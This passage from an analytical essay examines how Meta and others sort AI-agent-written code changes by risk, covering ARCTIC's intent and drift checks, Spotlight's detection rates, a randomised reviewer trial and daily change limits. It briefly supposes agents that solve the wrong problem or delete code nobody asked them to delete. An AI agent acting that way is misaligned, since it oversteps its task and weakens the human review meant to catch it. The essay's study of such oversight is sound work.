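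The experiment also affected the remaining reviews. Before it, 52% of approvals came without a comment. Afterwards, each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to about five, and the wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%, although the agent's warnings may have prompted some of these concerns.

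Still, one change caused an incident during the experiment. It altered how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled it high risk, so a person reviewed it, but the reviewer approved it.

### Authors who review their own agents' work

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta system, ARCTIC, which keeps a human reader but lets the author of an AI-written change fill that role instead of a colleague. It gives the author three kinds of help.

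One of ARCTIC's three aids is a statement of intent. A model infers why the developer wanted the change from sources such as the conversation with the agent, without access to the code. If the diff adds a five-second time limit, for example, the intent might be to stop the application hanging when another service doesn't respond. The second aid measures drift, the gap between that intent and what the agent did. A model describes the finished code in plain language without access to the conversation, and another compares the two descriptions and scores the gap from 0 to 100. The third aid, Spotlight, flags the parts of the code that most need a person's attention. If drift is low and Spotlight flags nothing, the author can attest that the change is correct and release it without a colleague reviewing it first.

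Drift scores could catch an agent that solved the wrong problem or deleted something nobody had asked it to delete. They would probably have missed the changes that caused Cloudflare's 2025 outages, because those changes did what the engineers intended but failed when they interacted with other parts of the system.

The absence of a Spotlight comment is weak evidence that a change is safe. Maddila and colleagues tested Spotlight on 208 changes with a known problem and 90 without. It commented on 58% of the problem changes, but its top five comments pointed to a real defect in only about 10%. Their averages imply that it also commented on about 38% of the clean changes. When Spotlight doesn't comment, the odds that a change has a problem therefore fall by only about a third. The test also excluded problems that a reviewer couldn't identify from the diff, and the 2025 outages would have been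 among them.

Meta's existing AI reviewer, which also appears to be part of RADAR's review stage, did worse, commenting on only 24% of the problem changes. RADAR uses it for a narrower job, approving simple edits that have already passed other filters, but the result suggests those filters account for much of RADAR's good record.

Self-reviewed changes were reverted 0.33% of the time, compared with 0.17% for standard changes, though Meta has attributed no defects to the self-reviewed ones. The difference could be chance. Maddila and colleagues don't say how many changes were self-reviewed, but the rollout was small, with 78 authors a week completing a self-review by late spring. One revert in 300 changes would give a rate of 0.33%, and at the standard rate, 300 changes would include at least one revert about 40% of the time.

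Even if the difference is real, it doesn't contradict RADAR's results. RADAR handles changes that several filters have judged simple, while ARCTIC covers AI-written changes by teams that volunteered for an early trial, which may be larger and harder. The comparison groups also differ. If half of ARCTIC's "standard" changes had gone through RADAR and been reverted a third as often as the other half, the 0.17% average would combine rates of about 0.09% and 0.26%. Self-reviewed changes would then look only slightly worse than those reviewed by colleagues. People reviewing their own changes may also miss mistakes that a colleague would notice, but neither study tests this by randomly deciding who reviews a change.

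### The case for sorting

The best evidence that sorting improves review comes from a randomised trial at Meta, reported in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues. The trial covered 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. Half went through normal review. For the other half, Meta assigned an additional reviewer who knew the code, and warned a change's author if they tried to release it without approval from a suitable expert. The author could override the warning.

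Authors in the second group abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.56% more changes fell below the high-risk threshold. Reviewers wrote about 6% more comments, but the time from submission to release rose by less than half a percent. Because assignment was random, easier changes can't explain these results. But the researchers measured comments and risk scores, not incidents, and an author may be able to lower a score without making the code safer. Authors could also clear the warning by adding a way to switch the change off quickly, so the trial partly tested a control that acts after approval.

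Sorting also looks better when compared with how people actually review. Exempting a documentation fix from careful review would lose something, but many such changes are already approved with a quick click. Agarwal and colleagues found practitioners sharply divided over whether human review is still necessary. Some would leave it to AI reviewers or let agents check their own work. RADAR and Vercel are more cautious and still require human review for changes they classify as dangerous.

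### Small changes and past incidents

The main objection is that a change can look minor and still cause a global outage. Cloudflare's July 2019 firewall rule was a routine addition that would not block any traffic, and its December 2025 change turned off an internal tool. A classifier given only the text and stated purpose of each change could easily have rated either as low risk.

Risk scores are also based on past incidents. In the model Mockus and colleagues describe, the strongest predictor was whether a change touched a file that an earlier incident-causing change had touched. Larger changes scored as riskier, while changes to new or recent files scored as safer, partly because little else is likely to use them right away. Google's quota check is a counterexample, since it did no harm for two weeks and then crashed worldwide. Vercel similarly treats code behind a switched-off feature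 flag as low risk, which is reasonable only if a person carefully reviews the later change that turns the flag on.

Meta's newer score comes from a language model that reads the change, so it may reflect dangers that these simple measures miss. But the model's training still depends on which past changes caused incidents, and has mostly used code. Meta (2025) called configuration changes another large source of incidents and said its models of their risk were at an earlier stage. The randomised trial excluded configuration changes.

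Another weakness is that the score estimates how likely an incident is, not how much harm it would do. In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 dangerous changes went unflagged. If their incidents were three times as harmful on average as those from the 60 flagged changes, they would cause two thirds of the total harm. Rules based on what a change can reach address this better. For example, a rule could require a staged release or a specialist's review for any setting that goes to every machine within seconds, even if its score is low.

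Human review may also have made some kinds of change look safer than they are. If reviewers have regularly corrected an agent's mistakes, few of those mistakes will have become incidents, and its work may seem ready for exemption. RADAR's limit on rejections helps, but a reviewer can ask for a correction without rejecting the change. Adams and colleagues report that only 59% of the changes that RACER released needed no human revisions. Meta could check for this by having people read a random 1% of exempt changes, or about 250 on a busy day, and record what they would have corrected.

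Exempting changes from human review also reduces what people learn from each other. DX warns that many sensible exemptions could together remove one of the main ways teams come to understand their software. Adams and colleagues think the trade-off is favourable for now, because the exempt changes are unlike those people normally review, but think it could worsen as automation spreads.

### Limits on the number of changes

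Unlike RADAR's other checks, its daily limits reduce harm without anyone having to identify the bad change. Suppose a runbook's prompt has a flaw that breaks one change in 100, and people take two days to notice. At ten changes a day, the runbook will have released 20, probably all sound. At 2,000 a day, it will have released 4,000, and engineers will have about 40 faults to find and undo. RADAR gives higher limits to runbooks with better records, so a flaw in one of those runbooks can do more damage before anyone reacts.

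A limit for each source doesn't cap the total. Thirteen runbooks at the highest limit could together release 26,000 changes a day. A limit also doesn't help when a single change can cause an outage, as in Cloudflare's case.

Code freezes are an older and blunter way to limit changes. Meta used to block nearly all changes during holidays and major events, when an outage would do the most harm. It now uses risk scores to let safer changes through. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem during live events at Amazon's Prime Video. In Meta's winter 2023 freeze, according to Mockus and colleagues, the system held back 16% of changes, and their authors released about a third of those after giving a reason. Meta released 42% more changes than in the previous winter's freeze and had 52% fewer incidents. The results are encouraging,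 but they compare only two winters, and other things may have improved in between. Because a freeze only postpones changes, some of the incidents it avoids may also happen later.

Other limits protect reviewers more directly. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) recommends flagging agents' pull requests that add more than 500 lines, rejecting complex ones that lack a plan and closing those still unfinished after 14 days. These rules would keep the review queue manageable, but a size limit wouldn't flag a dangerous one-line change. If a company limited only the number of pull requests, authors might combine several changes into one pull request, which would be harder to review and undo.

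The strictest option is to let agents propose only as many changes as people can read. A company could apply this limit only to high-risk changes, stopping agents from submitting more of them whenever the review queue reaches a set length.
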